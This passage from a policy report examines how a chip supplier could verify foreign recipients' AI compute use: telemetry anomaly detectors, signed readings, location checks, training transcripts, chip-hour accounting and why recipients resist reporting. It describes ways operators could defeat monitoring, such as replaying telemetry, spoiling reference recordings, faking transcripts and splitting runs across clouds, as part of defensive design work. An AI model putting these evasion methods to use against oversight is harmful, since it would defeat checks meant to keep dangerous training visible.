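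To get only one false alarm a day from the whole cluster, a verifier would need a monitor that raises one per chip every 137 years on average. Showing that a monitor is this reliable would take about 150,000 chip-days without a false alarm. That is too long a test for one laboratory chip, but the cluster could complete it in three days if everyone could be sure that the operator was honest about the work it ran during that time.

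The verifier could also reduce the number of alarms by responding only to those that last an hour. This would probably exclude nearly all the false ones, since the single false alarm in Kimpson's test ended quickly, whereas a large hidden run would keep the alarm on for most of the run. Waiting an hour would lose little, because a three-second delay is far shorter than necessary for a run that lasts 58 days.

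A large run also uses many chips at the same time. At 5,700 false alarms an hour, the verifier would see about 95 new ones a minute. A hidden job on 1,000 chips would add around 1,000 alarms within a few seconds, which would be easy to notice. However, this comparison assumes that false alarms are independent. A software update that slightly changed how every chip handled inference might trigger false alarms across the whole cluster at once.

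The verifier would not need to put a probe on every chip. If it put probes on 50 of the 50,000 chips, chosen at random, and a hidden run used 5,000 chips, the chance that at least one probe was on a chip in the run would be 99.5%. For a run on 500 chips, the chance would be only about 40%. At Kimpson's rate, 50 probes would produce about 136 false alarms a day before any filtering, which a small team could handle. The verifier would have to keep changing which chips it monitored, which would require regular site visits.

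### Why the reference recording has to be honest

Kimpson's method depends entirely on the recordings of declared work, known as the reference. The detector uses some of them to learn what the work looks like and others to set how unusual a reading must be to raise an alarm. The verifier has to make the recordings on the operator's own chips while the operator is running them, so a dishonest operator could spoil the reference.

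A mistake in the reference can be obvious. When Kimpson left idle time out of the reference, the monitor's alarm was on for 99.97% of the time the chip was idle. A verifier who saw this could record the missing work and start again.

Other mistakes leave no such sign. Kimpson also tried using idle time to set the alarm level without including it in the recordings the detector learned from. The monitor then missed all 188 hidden episodes and raised no alarms on declared work, so on an ordinary day it would have looked the same to the verifier as a good monitor. Detection of one hidden run also fell from 100% to zero when training made up about 5% of the recordings used to set the alarm level.

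The reference also has to cover several days. In a rough check, a detector using a reference made from a few minutes of one day's work flagged 29% of the same kind of work on other days. When Kimpson used recordings from several days, the detector flagged only 0.6% of the windows in which the chip was generating text on the test day.

The verifier can test a monitor that has raised no alarms by running known training on the chip and checking whether the monitor flags it. The monitor that missed all the hidden episodes flagged only 0.17% of such training, so a single test would have exposed it. Ordinary, open training isn't enough for this test, because the monitor with 5% training in its reference still detected it, so the test has to resemble what the operator might hide.

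Nuclear warhead inspectors have a similar problem, because they have to know that a reference object is a real warhead before they can compare other warheads with it. For AI chips, the verifier would need to watch closely enough while the recording is made to be sure that no training takes place. A supplier could require this in the sales contract and make the recordings when the chips are first installed, before the recipient has its own work to hide. It would have to repeat the recordings whenever the declared work changed.

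### Signed readings

A cloud company can use telemetry to monitor its customers if it controls the software that reads the counters. This is the easier of the two cases that Rahman and Tajdari consider. The company doesn't always have that control, because some customers rent whole machines and install their own operating systems. Its control also doesn't help a foreign verifier who has to check on the company itself.

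An operator that controls its own servers can forge the readings, or save the telemetry from an ordinary day of inference and send it again while training a model. Gargiulo and Kulp point out that no improvement to the detector can solve this, since the detector would be judging false data. Rahman and Tajdari's results therefore assume that the operator can't do it. They list the protections that would make this true:

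- The monitoring program must get its readings from a part of the chip that the operator's software can't alter.
- The chip must sign the readings with a key built into the hardware, and each message must include something new, so that the operator can't reuse an old one.
- The server must check at startup that nobody has replaced the monitoring program with one that labels everything as inference.

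*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* reports that the H100 already contains counters for operations, memory accesses, network traffic and power. But these counters were designed for finding faults and are accessible through firmware, so the paper ranks them as the weakest option against a determined operator. It describes two stronger designs. One spreads thousands of small security circuits across the chip, which would take up less than 1% of an H100. The other puts a separate processor in a sealed enclosure to check everything entering or leaving the chip. Either could count operations directly, the measurement a compute-use report needs most, but the paper says this kind of metering still requires research.

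NVIDIA's Fleet Intelligence is probably the closest product on the market. The company announced it in December 2025 and now offers it free to owners, operators and cloud tenants of its data-center chips. NVIDIA says that customers choose whether to install the software and that it can't change how a chip operates. According to NVIDIA's *Fleet Intelligence User Guide*, a dashboard shows each machine's utilization, temperature and power, and keeps the data for a year by default. A record of the 58-day run would still exist when the next half-yearly report was due. But the customer controls the account, and neither the supplier nor its government has a right to see the data.

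Fleet Intelligence does include a signed check of each chip's firmware and configuration. Every day, or whenever the customer asks, the chip measures both and signs the result, and an NVIDIA server compares it with the expected values. A match shows that the chip is genuine and its firmware is unmodified. NVIDIA does not describe the signature as covering the power and utilization readings, which the operator's own computer collects and sends. The check is available on the newer Blackwell and Vera Rubin chips but not on the Hopper generation, so the 50,000 H100s would not have it.

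Unsigned telemetry is still worth asking for, because a recipient that sent false readings would have to keep them consistent with its electricity use, its billing records and its own reports for months. It is more useful for detecting carelessness than for detecting a run that a government is determined to hide.

### Location is a separate question

Much of the political debate about "chip tracking" concerns where chips are, because the US government wants to stop smugglers from taking them to China. The most common proposal is to time a chip's reply to a trusted server. No signal travels faster than light, so if a chip answers a server in Singapore within 10 milliseconds, it must be within 1,500 kilometers, which rules out mainland China. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, a report from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), finds that software alone could do this fairly cheaply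 in the near future.

*Tracking AI Chips*, a September 2026 report from CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, is more cautious. It finds that the best available method is timed signals, with physical inspections to follow up on suspicious results. This method would give investigators leads and make smuggling more expensive, but CSET also sees significant shortcomings that it thinks have had too little attention. It recommends making one body responsible for knowing where each chip should be, even after several resales, and having an independent organization run the servers.

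Fleet Intelligence gives a weaker indication of location. Customers group their own machines by data center, state or country, so the dashboard shows whatever location they entered. MIT Technology Review reported that the tool could indicate which country chips were in, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Was Feasible, MIT Technology Review Reports* (2026). NVIDIA confirmed this to Reuters but would not say whether the tool could prevent smuggling.

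The Chip Security Act, a bill introduced in Congress in May 2025, would require some form of location check. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it by voice vote on March 26, 2026, a week after prosecutors charged a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro with diverting NVIDIA chips to Chinese buyers, according to Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026). In July, Senator Banks's office posted a news item, *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026), which said that the Senate's annual defense bill would include the act. In mid-November the act was still under negotiation, and the final text of the defense bill was due in December.

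The committee's version would give the Commerce Department up to a year to require a "chip security mechanism" on advanced chips that go abroad. Timed signals are one option. An earlier draft, the House Rules Committee's *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025), also lists periodic audits at the buyer's site and certificates from American companies that all their chips are accounted for. Rehman (2026), in the blog post *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, objects that "periodic" audits need not be random or at short notice, so an owner could move things before the inspectors arrived. According to the Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act*, which supports the bill, the bill states that it does not require remote shutdown or other features that could hinder a chip, which many buyers worry about.

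The chip industry has disagreed about whether this is possible. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, of which NVIDIA is a member, called the tracking requirements "potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster, one of the bill's sponsors, told MIT Technology Review that NVIDIA's representatives had said privately that they could do it. They put nothing in writing, and NVIDIA did not respond to requests for comment.

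The bill, if passed, would require a mechanism to verify only whether chips have been illegally diverted, not what they compute. But for a timed signal to be convincing, the chip must sign its reply with a key that the owner can't copy to another machine, and signed telemetry needs the same kind of key. If the Commerce Department chose timed signals, chipmakers would therefore have to build and maintain part of what a verifier needs to check how chips are used. They would still have to protect the readings themselves, and a supplier would need another legal basis, such as a license condition or a sales contract, to ask for them.

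## Could a verifier confirm that a declared run is what it claims to be?

Signed readings could show that 50,000 chips spent 58 days training, but not which model they trained or whether the developer's total of 10^26 operations is right. To check those claims, a verifier needs evidence from the training process. It also needs records complete enough to rule out a second, undeclared run.

### Snapshots, a transcript and a partial re-run

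Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, set out a scheme that much later work builds on. (Chinchilla was a large language model of 2022.) It relies on the fact that a model's weights at any moment depend on their starting values, the settings, and the training data in the order the model received it. Someone who gives a false account of the training should find it very hard to make that account lead to the same weights. The scheme works as follows:

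1. At random moments, the chip's firmware (its built-in control software) briefly pauses the chip and copies the weights in its memory. A large model is spread over many chips, so each copy contains only part of it.
2. The owner stores the copy. The firmware computes a hash, a short code that would no longer match if anyone altered the copy, and keeps it on the chip or sends it to a server the verifier trusts.
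3. The developer keeps a training transcript, which consists of the settings, the training data in order, and full copies of the weights saved at intervals, known as checkpoints.
4. An inspector picks chips at random, checks their serial numbers, looks for signs of tampering and reads the hashes.
5. For each hash, the developer has to produce the matching weights and the transcript of the run that created them.
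6. The verifier picks some pairs of neighboring checkpoints, repeats the training from the earlier one, and checks that the result is close to the later one.

The snapshots have to come at random moments, or the developer could put fake weights in memory just before each one. The re-running happens on a "trusted cluster", a set of chips that both sides trust and that has no outside connection. The developer can load its data and weights there without the verifier seeing them, and only the result of the check comes out.

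If the transcript passes verification, the verifier can calculate the total operations from the size of the model and the number of tokens, without assuming a utilization figure, and then calculate the utilization the run achieved. A total of 10^26 operations in 69 million chip-hours implies utilization of about 40%. If the transcript accounts for only 5 × 10^25 operations, utilization was 20%, so either the run was inefficient or the chips were also doing something else.

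### How many chips to inspect

Shavit's examples assume that each chip takes a snapshot every ten days on average. Snapshots from early in a run prove little, because the developer could have stopped before reaching the threshold. Shavit therefore counts only snapshots taken after a run passes the threshold, and calculates the chance of catching runs at least twice as large as the threshold.

With a threshold of 5 × 10^25 operations, only the last 29 days of the 58-day run would count. About 94% of the run's 50,000 chips would take at least one snapshot in that time. If the recipient owned a million chips, an inspector who picked 48 at random would have a 90% chance of finding at least one of those snapshots. For a run on 5,000 chips, the inspector would need to pick about 490 for the same chance.

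Shavit also estimates the effort needed to catch any run of about 10^25 operations worldwide within a month of its end. If there were 10 million chips, each three times as fast as an H100, inspectors would have to check about 232,000 chips a year. At 1,000 chips per inspector, they would need 232 inspectors, fewer than the 280 the International Atomic Energy Agency had in 2021. The world probably has more computing power than the estimate assumes, since Nvidia alone is shipping the equivalent of 23 million H100s this year. Still, the estimate suggests that sampling would not need an enormous bureaucracy.

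### Assumptions and costs

The chips must block any firmware that lacks the logging function. Shavit accepts that an owner with unlimited physical access could defeat this protection, and relies on inspectors to notice the damage. Many chips already in use don't have the necessary security features. The firmware must also find the weights, which different programs store in different parts of memory.

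The scheme also assumes that the verifier has a directory of who owns every chip, starting at the factory. Without it, a recipient could train on chips that no inspector would pick. Shavit also knew of no straightforward way to tell training from other work such as climate modeling, so the scheme would have to let owners exempt some chips from logging. It could then show only that no prohibited run took place on the remaining chips. The telemetry detectors described in the previous section might reduce the number of exemptions.

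The hardest requirement is that nobody can fake a transcript. A developer might falsely claim that a snapshot shows random starting weights, before any training. Or it might report one long run as several short ones, each beginning where the last one ended. Shavit would prevent this by requiring the starting weights to come from a public random-number generator, so that the verifier can reproduce them. A developer that starts from a downloaded model such as Kimi K3 can't generate its starting weights this way, and would have to show that they match the published ones.

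Shavit does not give a measured overhead for the whole scheme. Each snapshot may delay every chip in the run, the developer has to store the checkpoints, and the verifier needs chips for the re-runs. The computation needed to re-run a segment depends on how far apart the checkpoints are. If the developer saves 1,000 checkpoints during the 58-day run, or one about every 83 minutes, each segment between two checkpoints takes about 69,000 chip-hours.

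If 10% of the segments are false, the verifier has to re-run 44 random ones to have a 99% chance of including a false one. That takes about 3 million chip-hours, or 4.4% of the original run, and would occupy a trusted cluster of 1,000 H100s for about four months. With 10,000 checkpoints, the same number of re-runs would take a tenth as much computation. But if each checkpoint takes up 10 terabytes, the developer would have to store 100 petabytes. Shavit thinks developers would accept a 1% overhead much more readily than a 20% one.

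### Later work on proofs of training

Shavit's last step comes from "proof of learning", a method for showing who trained a model, for example in an ownership dispute. *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think* (2022) found that fake proofs could pass the original version's checks. A reporting condition needs a stronger proof, because the developer knows the true transcript and may be willing to spend more on a fake than the run cost.

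Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, developed a less compute-intensive check that a verifier can apply to every segment. A language model predicts text it has just trained on slightly better than new text, and this advantage gradually fades. The verifier can therefore test whether each checkpoint shows this advantage on the data that the developer says came just before it. With a sample of 1% of the data, the check takes about 1.3% of the compute used for training. For the 58-day run, that is about 900,000 chip-hours, or 37 days on 1,000 H100s, not counting any re-running.

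They also calculate the starting weights and the order of the data from the dataset. Changing a single item alters both, so a developer can't easily construct a false dataset that leads to the weights it already has.

The researchers tried several kinds of cheating on GPT-2, an older language model with 124 million weights. Their tests detected a transcript that joined two runs and another with invented checkpoints in the middle. The researchers could also estimate how much of the declared data the developer had left out of training.

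Undeclared extra data is harder to find, because the verifier doesn't know what to test for. Re-running a segment revealed the addition even when the extra material was only 5%, but the verifier has to choose the right segment. The researchers say their defenses would miss a developer that added a modest amount of data to a few segments. This is a serious gap if the supplier is mainly worried about something such as a small collection of viral DNA in an otherwise ordinary dataset.

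The method also doesn't work for reinforcement learning, where much of the data doesn't exist until the model produces it. This is a bigger problem now than it was in 2023, because developers now put so much compute into post-training. The largest model in the experiments had a billion weights, about 1% of the number that Kimi K3 uses for each token.

According to *OVIG* (2026), it is difficult to make optimized training systems repeat a calculation bit for bit. A verifier who re-runs training therefore has to allow for small differences, which a dishonest developer might exploit. A cryptographic proof could give a much stronger guarantee, but such proofs still take too much computation for routine use on large models. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* puts cryptographic proof of training among the least mature of the 20 mechanisms it covers.

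Another approach is to create trustworthy records during training. *AIBoMGen* (2026) describes a working prototype that signs a record of the data, the settings and the finished model. So far it handles only fairly simple models that use tables or images to classify things or make predictions. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes a secure processor beside each chip that would issue "receipts" for the data the chip processed. One unsolved problem is that a developer could bring in extra computation disguised as training data, for example by training on a stronger model's answers.

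### Making the chip-hours add up

Even a perfect proof covers only the run the developer declared. To rule out an undeclared run, the verifier has to account for the rest of the chips' time. It can start with ordinary bookkeeping, by comparing the chips delivered, the chips installed, the hours billed and the hours declared.

Suppose the owner of the 50,000-chip cluster files a return for a half-year of 182 days. The chips were available for 218 million chip-hours, and the owner accounts for them like this:

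| Entry | Chip-hours | Record to compare it with |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Available time | 218 million | Deliveries and a count of installed chips |
| The declared 58-day run | 69 million | Training-run notification and transcript |
| Serving users | 112 million | Customers' invoices and payments |
| Experiments and small training jobs | 14 million | Job logs |
| Repairs and idle time | 11 million | Maintenance logs and electricity use |
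| Unexplained | 12 million | None |

The unexplained hours are only about 5% of the total, but at 40% utilization they are enough for 1.7 × 10^25 operations, well above the EU's threshold. They are far too few for a second run of 10^26 operations, which would need another 69 million chip-hours, or almost a third of the available time. At a site with 500,000 chips, the same run would take only about 3% of the available time, so the owner's records would have to be ten times as precise to rule it out.

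A false label could hide much more training than a gap in the records could. The 112 million hours labeled as serving users would be enough for one and a half more runs of the same size. If outside customers bought that time, the verifier can compare the owner's invoices with the customers' payments. If the company used it for its own products, there may be no invoices, and the verifier would have to rely on sensors that can distinguish training from inference.

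A verifier also needs to check the number of chips. If the supplier delivered 50,000 and an inspector finds 45,000, the missing 5,000 could perform 10^25 operations somewhere else in 58 days. If the owner has billed for more chip-hours than its declared chips could provide, it either has undeclared chips or has overcharged its customers.

This works best when the records come from different parties, because an operator can easily make its own files agree. Avellar and Grunewald suggest following a random sample of chips through contracts, shipping documents, carriers' tracking data and warehouse receipts. They rate the method's effectiveness as low on its own because companies can forge documents. BIS's export records show how many chips a buyer has received over time, not how many it still has. Data centers approved as validated end users must keep inventory logs and report twice a year,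 but the general record-keeping rules do not require such logs.

Serial numbers are not proof either. In the 2026 Super Micro case, prosecutors allege that smugglers set up non-working copies of servers, with labels and serial-number stickers, in place of equipment they had already sent to China. One defendant allegedly posed as an assistant from the data center's law firm during the inspection. Avellar and Grunewald advise inspectors to check that the machines actually work. They also recommend that the company submit its representatives' names and credentials in advance, so that inspectors can check them on arrival.

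### Runs divided among several cloud companies

A developer could rent from several cloud companies so that none of them sees a run above the threshold. If five companies each supplied about 14 million chip-hours, each would see 2 × 10^25 operations. The developer could use them one after another, moving the partly trained model about every 12 days. It could also use all five at once and have the sites exchange updates, though this is technically harder.

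A cloud company can fairly easily add up a customer's jobs on its own machines. But *Governing Through the Cloud* and *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) both conclude that runs split among several cloud companies are hard to detect unless the companies share information.

In *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible*, Seferis and Fist (2026) propose that cloud companies send records of large jobs to a central body, using codes instead of customers' names. That body would add up jobs that could belong to the same run and look for heavy data traffic between jobs running at the same time. Seferis and Fist conclude that this would probably be feasible and practical.

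Their case is reasoned from assumptions and has not been tested on real records. They assume that fewer than ten companies can host the largest runs, and that these companies know who their customers are and will pool their records. Pooling may be the hardest part politically, because it needs cooperation between the United States, the EU and China. If the five customers in the example were shell companies, the central body would also have to know that they had the same owner. And the cloud companies would have to report jobs far smaller than the run they were trying to detect, which means more reports about ordinary customers.

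Seferis and Fist say their method would miss a run whose separate parts hardly need to communicate. Nobody had shown that such a run could work at the frontier when they wrote, but they recommend watching for it. Chips that a developer owns would also be missing from the cloud companies' records, so a chip supplier would need a similar report from every large owner.

### Six layers of evidence

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp et al., 2025) divides the verifier's job into four questions. Did the declared work happen as described? Do the model and its data meet the rules? Did the known chips do anything else? Are there chips the verifier doesn't know about? A cheater will exploit the question the verifier is worst at answering, so the system is about as reliable as its weakest part.

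They describe six largely independent layers of verification, each of which could in principle answer all four questions:

| Layer | What it could contribute | Main difficulty | Readiness |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Security features in the chips | Signed records of code, data and results | Flaws are hard to fix after sale | Basic versions exist, but are not secure enough |
| Network taps | Samples of the data that chips exchange | The strongest version needs redesigned hardware | Needs development |
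| Sensors, with partial re-running | A check on declared work and on total use | Imprecise, and needs a trusted cluster | Needs research |
| Whistleblower programs | Reports from people who took part | Depends on how many people know, and their loyalty | Could start soon |
| Staff interviews | Contradictions between people's accounts | Staff may lie convincingly | Could start soon |
| National intelligence | Evidence that needs no cooperation | Other countries can't easily check it | In use for other purposes |

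The layers are useful together because they fail for different reasons. A false transcript might pass a few re-runs, but engineers would have to prepare it, and one of them might reveal it. A small, loyal team might keep the secret, but it would still have to explain the chip-hours and electricity it used. Sensors can't find chips at a site nobody knows about, but delivery records may show that some chips are missing.

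Secrets are probably easier to expose when training a model takes more people. Baker and colleagues count 287 named contributors to GPT-4, 529 to Llama 3 and 1,254 to Gemini. They warn that automation could reduce the number of people involved, which would weaken interviews and whistleblower programs. People would still have to build and maintain the data center.

Baker and colleagues found a plausible answer to every problem they identified, but they expect that determined states could get around the technical layers of verification until researchers make substantial progress. Chip-based verification would use the kind of security technology in which Intel counted 55 vulnerabilities in 2024, across its own products and AMD's.

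*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, by Scher and Thiergart, emphasizes that physical access can often make up for missing technology. If chips have no mechanism for verifying their location, for example, inspectors can count them and install cameras. Some problems remain difficult even with access. Scher and Thiergart call a data center that both sides trust enough for re-running computations "a tall order".

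They also suggest limiting what a cluster can do by putting chips in groups of, say, 128, with fast connections inside each group and slow ones to the outside. The slow connections could carry answers to users' questions but not the updates that a large training run needs. A 50,000-chip site would have about 390 such groups, and inspectors could check the cables without looking at code. MIRI's *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification* also finds the idea promising and calls for more research. The limit suits a recipient that has declared only inference, but not a developer with permission for a 58-day training run, which needs fast connections between groups.

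*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś et al., 2026) instead proposes monitoring every data connection between the cluster and the outside world. A device would hash the traffic, and the operator would store the originals. The verifier could later pick records at random and have a secure facility check them against the declared work. If 0.1% of the records were false, checking 3,200 would have a 96% chance of finding at least one. A recipient could still train a secret model inside the building, but would have trouble getting its weights or answers out unnoticed. The device is only a design so far, and the researchers expect a demonstration version to cost about as much as a small team of engineers for a few months.

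### What a supplier could ask for now

A supplier could already require delivery records, chip counts, inventory logs, billing data and staff interviews. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* rates cloud companies' billing records as ready to use. Snapshots in firmware, trusted clusters and reliable checks on reinforcement learning need more work.

The supplier could still require developers to keep transcripts now, before anyone can check them fully. Shavit suggested in 2023 that companies record and disclose hashed transcripts of their large runs. If a developer had to deposit a hash of its settings and data at the start of the 58-day run, and a hash of each checkpoint when it was saved, the developer could not secretly replace those files later. A verifier with better tests could then examine the run years after it ended, as long as the developer had kept the original files.

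## Why do recipients resist reporting?

Most of the checks described so far need the recipient's consent, and recipients have reasons to withhold it. Some have stated their reasons publicly, but usually in response to other measures, such as purchase caps or license requirements. No government has publicly required a foreign chip buyer to report its training runs, so any account of how buyers would respond is partly inference.

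### Run size and timing as trade secrets

In its March 2023 technical report on GPT-4, OpenAI gave "the competitive landscape" and safety as its reasons for leaving out the model's size, hardware, training compute and training method. Moonshot may have had the same reasons for not publishing the chips or chip-hours behind Kimi K3, but this is a guess. BIS accepted in its September 2024 proposal that developers' answers would be sensitive, and asked for comments on how it should collect and store them.

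A competitor that saw an advance notice of the 58-day run would learn that 50,000 H100s would be busy from, say, January 1. It could estimate the cost at about $139 million, using the $2 per chip-hour assumed earlier, and conclude that the model would not come out before March. It might then bring forward one of its own releases.

A training run's total compute gives away less than developers may fear. By the usual formula, 10^26 operations could mean 100 billion active weights trained on 167 trillion tokens, or 400 billion trained on 42 trillion. Knowing which design the developer chose would be more useful to a competitor than knowing the total, and a notice doesn't have to include it. Requiring dates is harder to defend. A notice sent after the model's release would reveal nothing useful to competitors, but it would also be too late for most of the supplier's purposes.

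Foreign recipients have an extra reason to worry, because their reports would go to the US government, and OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta are US companies. US export law would probably keep a report filed under a license from being published, but officials in one department could still show it to officials in another, and a foreign company would have trouble finding out if they did.

### What cloud companies owe their customers

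A cloud company that reports on its customers may break a promise to them and, in some places, the law. The EU's Data Act, which has applied since September 2025, requires cloud companies to prevent foreign governments from obtaining non-personal data held in the EU if handing it over would conflict with EU or national law. China's Data Security Law forbids organizations from giving data stored in China to foreign law-enforcement bodies without official approval. If BIS asked a Chinese cloud company that had bought H200s for a list of its remote users, the company might be unable to satisfy both governments.

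Customers have also become more suspicious of American cloud companies. In June 2025 Anton Carniaux, an executive at Microsoft France, told a French Senate inquiry under oath that he could not guarantee that French citizens' data would never reach the US government without French approval, though he said this had not happened. The senators were asking about the contents of files, which a compute-use report leaves out, but a customer who distrusts its provider may not care much about that difference.

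A report can omit most customers' names. The 50,000-chip cluster offers about 218 million chip-hours in a half-year, and 10^25 operations take about 6.9 million. If the cloud company had to name only customers above that amount, it would name at most 31, and in practice probably far fewer. It could report the rest in regional totals of the kind Heim and Egan suggested to BIS in 2023. This protects small customers well, but it doesn't help a large developer that doesn't want Washington to know it is renting 10,000 chips, which is the kind of customer the supplier most wants to hear about.

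### The H20 dispute

China has made the most explicit complaint about monitoring. On July 31, 2025, its internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, summoned Nvidia to explain alleged "backdoor" risks in the H20, a reduced-performance chip designed for the Chinese market. The regulator cited calls by American lawmakers for exported chips to carry tracking functions. It also said that, according to American AI experts, Nvidia's technology for locating chips and shutting them down remotely was mature. It told Nvidia to hand over documents but presented no technical evidence of a backdoor.

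Nvidia replied that its chips have no backdoors that would let anyone control them remotely. On August 5 its chief security officer, David Reber, argued on the company's blog that chips should never have such features. He wrote that a built-in off switch would be a weakness that hackers and hostile governments could find. He cited the Clipper chip, an encryption device with built-in access for US government investigators. The government promoted the chip in 1993, and a researcher soon found a flaw in it.

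Reber defended diagnostic and performance-monitoring software that customers knowingly choose to use. Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence service, announced four months later, fits that description. Nvidia's public position is therefore compatible with a buyer sharing its telemetry with a supplier under a contract, but not with a chip that the supplier's government can shut off.

Many analysts suspected that Beijing really wanted to steer buyers toward Huawei or gain something in trade talks. They may well be right, since reports soon followed that Chinese officials were discouraging companies from buying the H20. But the stated fear needs an answer whatever the motive, because other buyers may share it. Reuters reported in August 2025 that US authorities had hidden tracking devices in some shipments of AI servers that they thought might end up in China. The devices were not part of Nvidia's chips,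 but a buyer who had read the story would have reason to doubt a promise that nobody was watching its hardware.

A recipient could reasonably suspect that a reporting condition is the first part of a plan to add an off switch to the chips, which it would have refused. Reporting doesn't need an off switch, and a supplier could say so in the sales contract, but some people who propose reporting also propose the switch. Belfield, for instance, proposes both notice of training runs and chips that need a renewed certificate to keep working.

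### Filing costs and unclear thresholds

The direct cost of filing looks small next to the cost of training. BIS's estimate for its 2024 proposal works out to about 330 hours per company per year. At an assumed $200 an hour, that is $66,000, or 0.05% of what the 58-day run would cost to rent. If filing took ten times as long as BIS estimated, it would cost 0.5%.

Recipients have complained more about unclear requirements. Two days after BIS released the November 2026 rule, Malaysia's trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, was asking Washington to clarify the licensing requirements and how the rule treats data centers that sell services to third parties, according to The Star's *Malaysia seeks US clarification on AI chip restrictions, investigates alleged re-exports* (2026). Malaysiakini's *Malaysia seeks US clarification on AI chip restrictions, probes alleged re-exports* (2026) adds that the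 government planned to notify 117 approved data-center projects once Washington had officially told it the requirements. The next day, The Star's *Clearer US chip rules sought* (2026) reported a call for clearer guidance and for help for companies facing the licensing rules.

An unclear threshold can cost an operator far more than filling in a form. Morrison Foerster advise operators with several sites to consider whether BIS would count those sites together, and whether to separate the computing power that serves Chinese-headquartered customers from the rest. An operator with two linked data centers might have to rebuild part of its network or turn customers away, perhaps unnecessarily. A compute threshold would create a similar problem if the supplier didn't say which operations counted. In the made-up project described earlier, the total ranged from 6 × 10^25 to 1.82 × 10^26 operations,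 depending on which ones were included.

This is the easiest complaint to address. The supplier can publish a counting method with worked examples and answer companies' questions in writing before they sign. BIS already issues advisory opinions, but the legal status of rentals that relied on its 2009 opinion is now open to dispute, so the supplier should also say how long its answers stay valid.

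### Unequal duties

The AI Diffusion Rule, which the Biden administration announced on January 13, 2025, left 17 of the EU's 27 members outside the group of close allies. The same day, Henna Virkkunen and Maroš Šefčovič of the European Commission expressed concern and argued that the EU was an economic opportunity for the United States, not a security risk. They were objecting to limits on purchases, but their objection would apply equally to a reporting duty that covered Poland and not Germany.

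A week later President Trump revoked the order behind the domestic reporting rule. Since then, a foreign company asked to give notice of a 10^26-operation run could point out that American developers have no such duty toward their own government. The US government can in principle visit, subpoena or regulate companies at home whenever it likes, but that does little to reassure a foreign competitor that has to disclose its plans now.

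The November 2026 rule is also unequal in which companies can avoid a license through reporting. Xinhua's *Singapore studies impact of new U.S. chip export controls* (2026) quotes a statement in which two Singaporean ministries noted that American companies are exempt from the five-country license requirement if reports are filed. A Singaporean company needs a license even if its supplier is willing to report. Reporting would burden such a company less than the license requirement does, so it might well ask for that option.

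Recipient governments also complain that information flows in only one direction. Ng (2026) reports in *S’pore studying US chip export restrictions, seeking ‘trusted access’ for legitimate businesses* that, according to Singapore's home affairs ministry, the US Department of Justice and the FBI did little to help with Singapore's investigations despite repeated requests. One of those investigations concerned the server maker Super Micro. Malaysia has asked Washington for the names of the companies that import advanced Nvidia chips into the country. The News International's *Malaysia asks US for Nvidia AI chip importers list* (2026) reports that Johari told parliament Malaysia could hardly enforce the American rules without knowing who the importers were.

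Johari's complaint suggests an easy concession. Exporters already send BIS monthly reports on some of the chips they ship to Malaysia, and BIS could pass the relevant entries to the Malaysian authorities, subject to its confidentiality rules. If recipients had to file compute-use reports as well, the host government could receive them at the same time as the supplier. Malaysia would then get something it has said it wants and have a reason to check the reports itself.

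### The fear of later restrictions

A recipient that reports honestly shows the supplier more clearly what to restrict next. It is hard to find a company that has said this in public, since saying so would invite suspicion. The evidence comes mostly from what has happened to buyers and countries that cooperated.

Nvidia designed the H20 to stay within the limits that BIS set in October 2023. In April 2025 the US government began requiring a license for it anyway, and Nvidia took a $4.5 billion charge on chips and orders it could no longer use. Three months later the government said it would grant licenses. None of this involved reporting, but a Chinese buyer would have learned from it that meeting the current conditions does not guarantee later deliveries.

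In June 2025 Singapore let BIS officers inspect goods, documents and end-use compliance at Megaspeed, a data-center company based there, according to *S’pore can facilitate US checks on AI chip use* (Tham, 2026). Seventeen months later Washington put Megaspeed and six related companies on its trade blacklist, and Singapore on the list of five countries with a higher risk of diversion. The listing was a response to suspected smuggling. Singapore's cooperation didn't prevent it, but there is no sign that cooperating made it worse.

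BIS says all five countries on the list present a higher-than-normal risk of diversion, but The Brazilian Report's *Washington makes Brazil ask permission for AI chips* (2026) notes that the rule does not explain why Brazil is included. The article suggests the most likely reason is a data center under construction at the port of Pecém, in Ceará state, intended for TikTok's owner, ByteDance. Souza's *Data center no Brasil*, a column for the Brazilian financial site InfoMoney, also uses that project to explain why Washington wants to know who uses chips installed in Brazil. If this inference is right, one site's expected customer led to a license requirement for the whole country. An operator elsewhere with a similar customer would hesitate to name that customer in a report.

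Aviation has a partial answer to this problem. American pilots can report their own mistakes to NASA, which removes their names before it shares the lessons. If pilots file within ten days, the aviation regulator generally won't fine them or suspend their license for an unintentional violation. The promise doesn't cover crimes or accidents. A chip supplier could similarly promise not to punish errors that a recipient reports itself, and not to use the figures in a report as the sole reason for refusing the next delivery.

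Such a promise would encourage honesty about small things. It would do little to ease recipients' fear of restrictions, because they know that a supplier that learned of a dangerous run would want to act on it. The supplier could at least fix the terms for the length of a contract, so that a lower threshold or a new question applied only to later orders.

### National sovereignty

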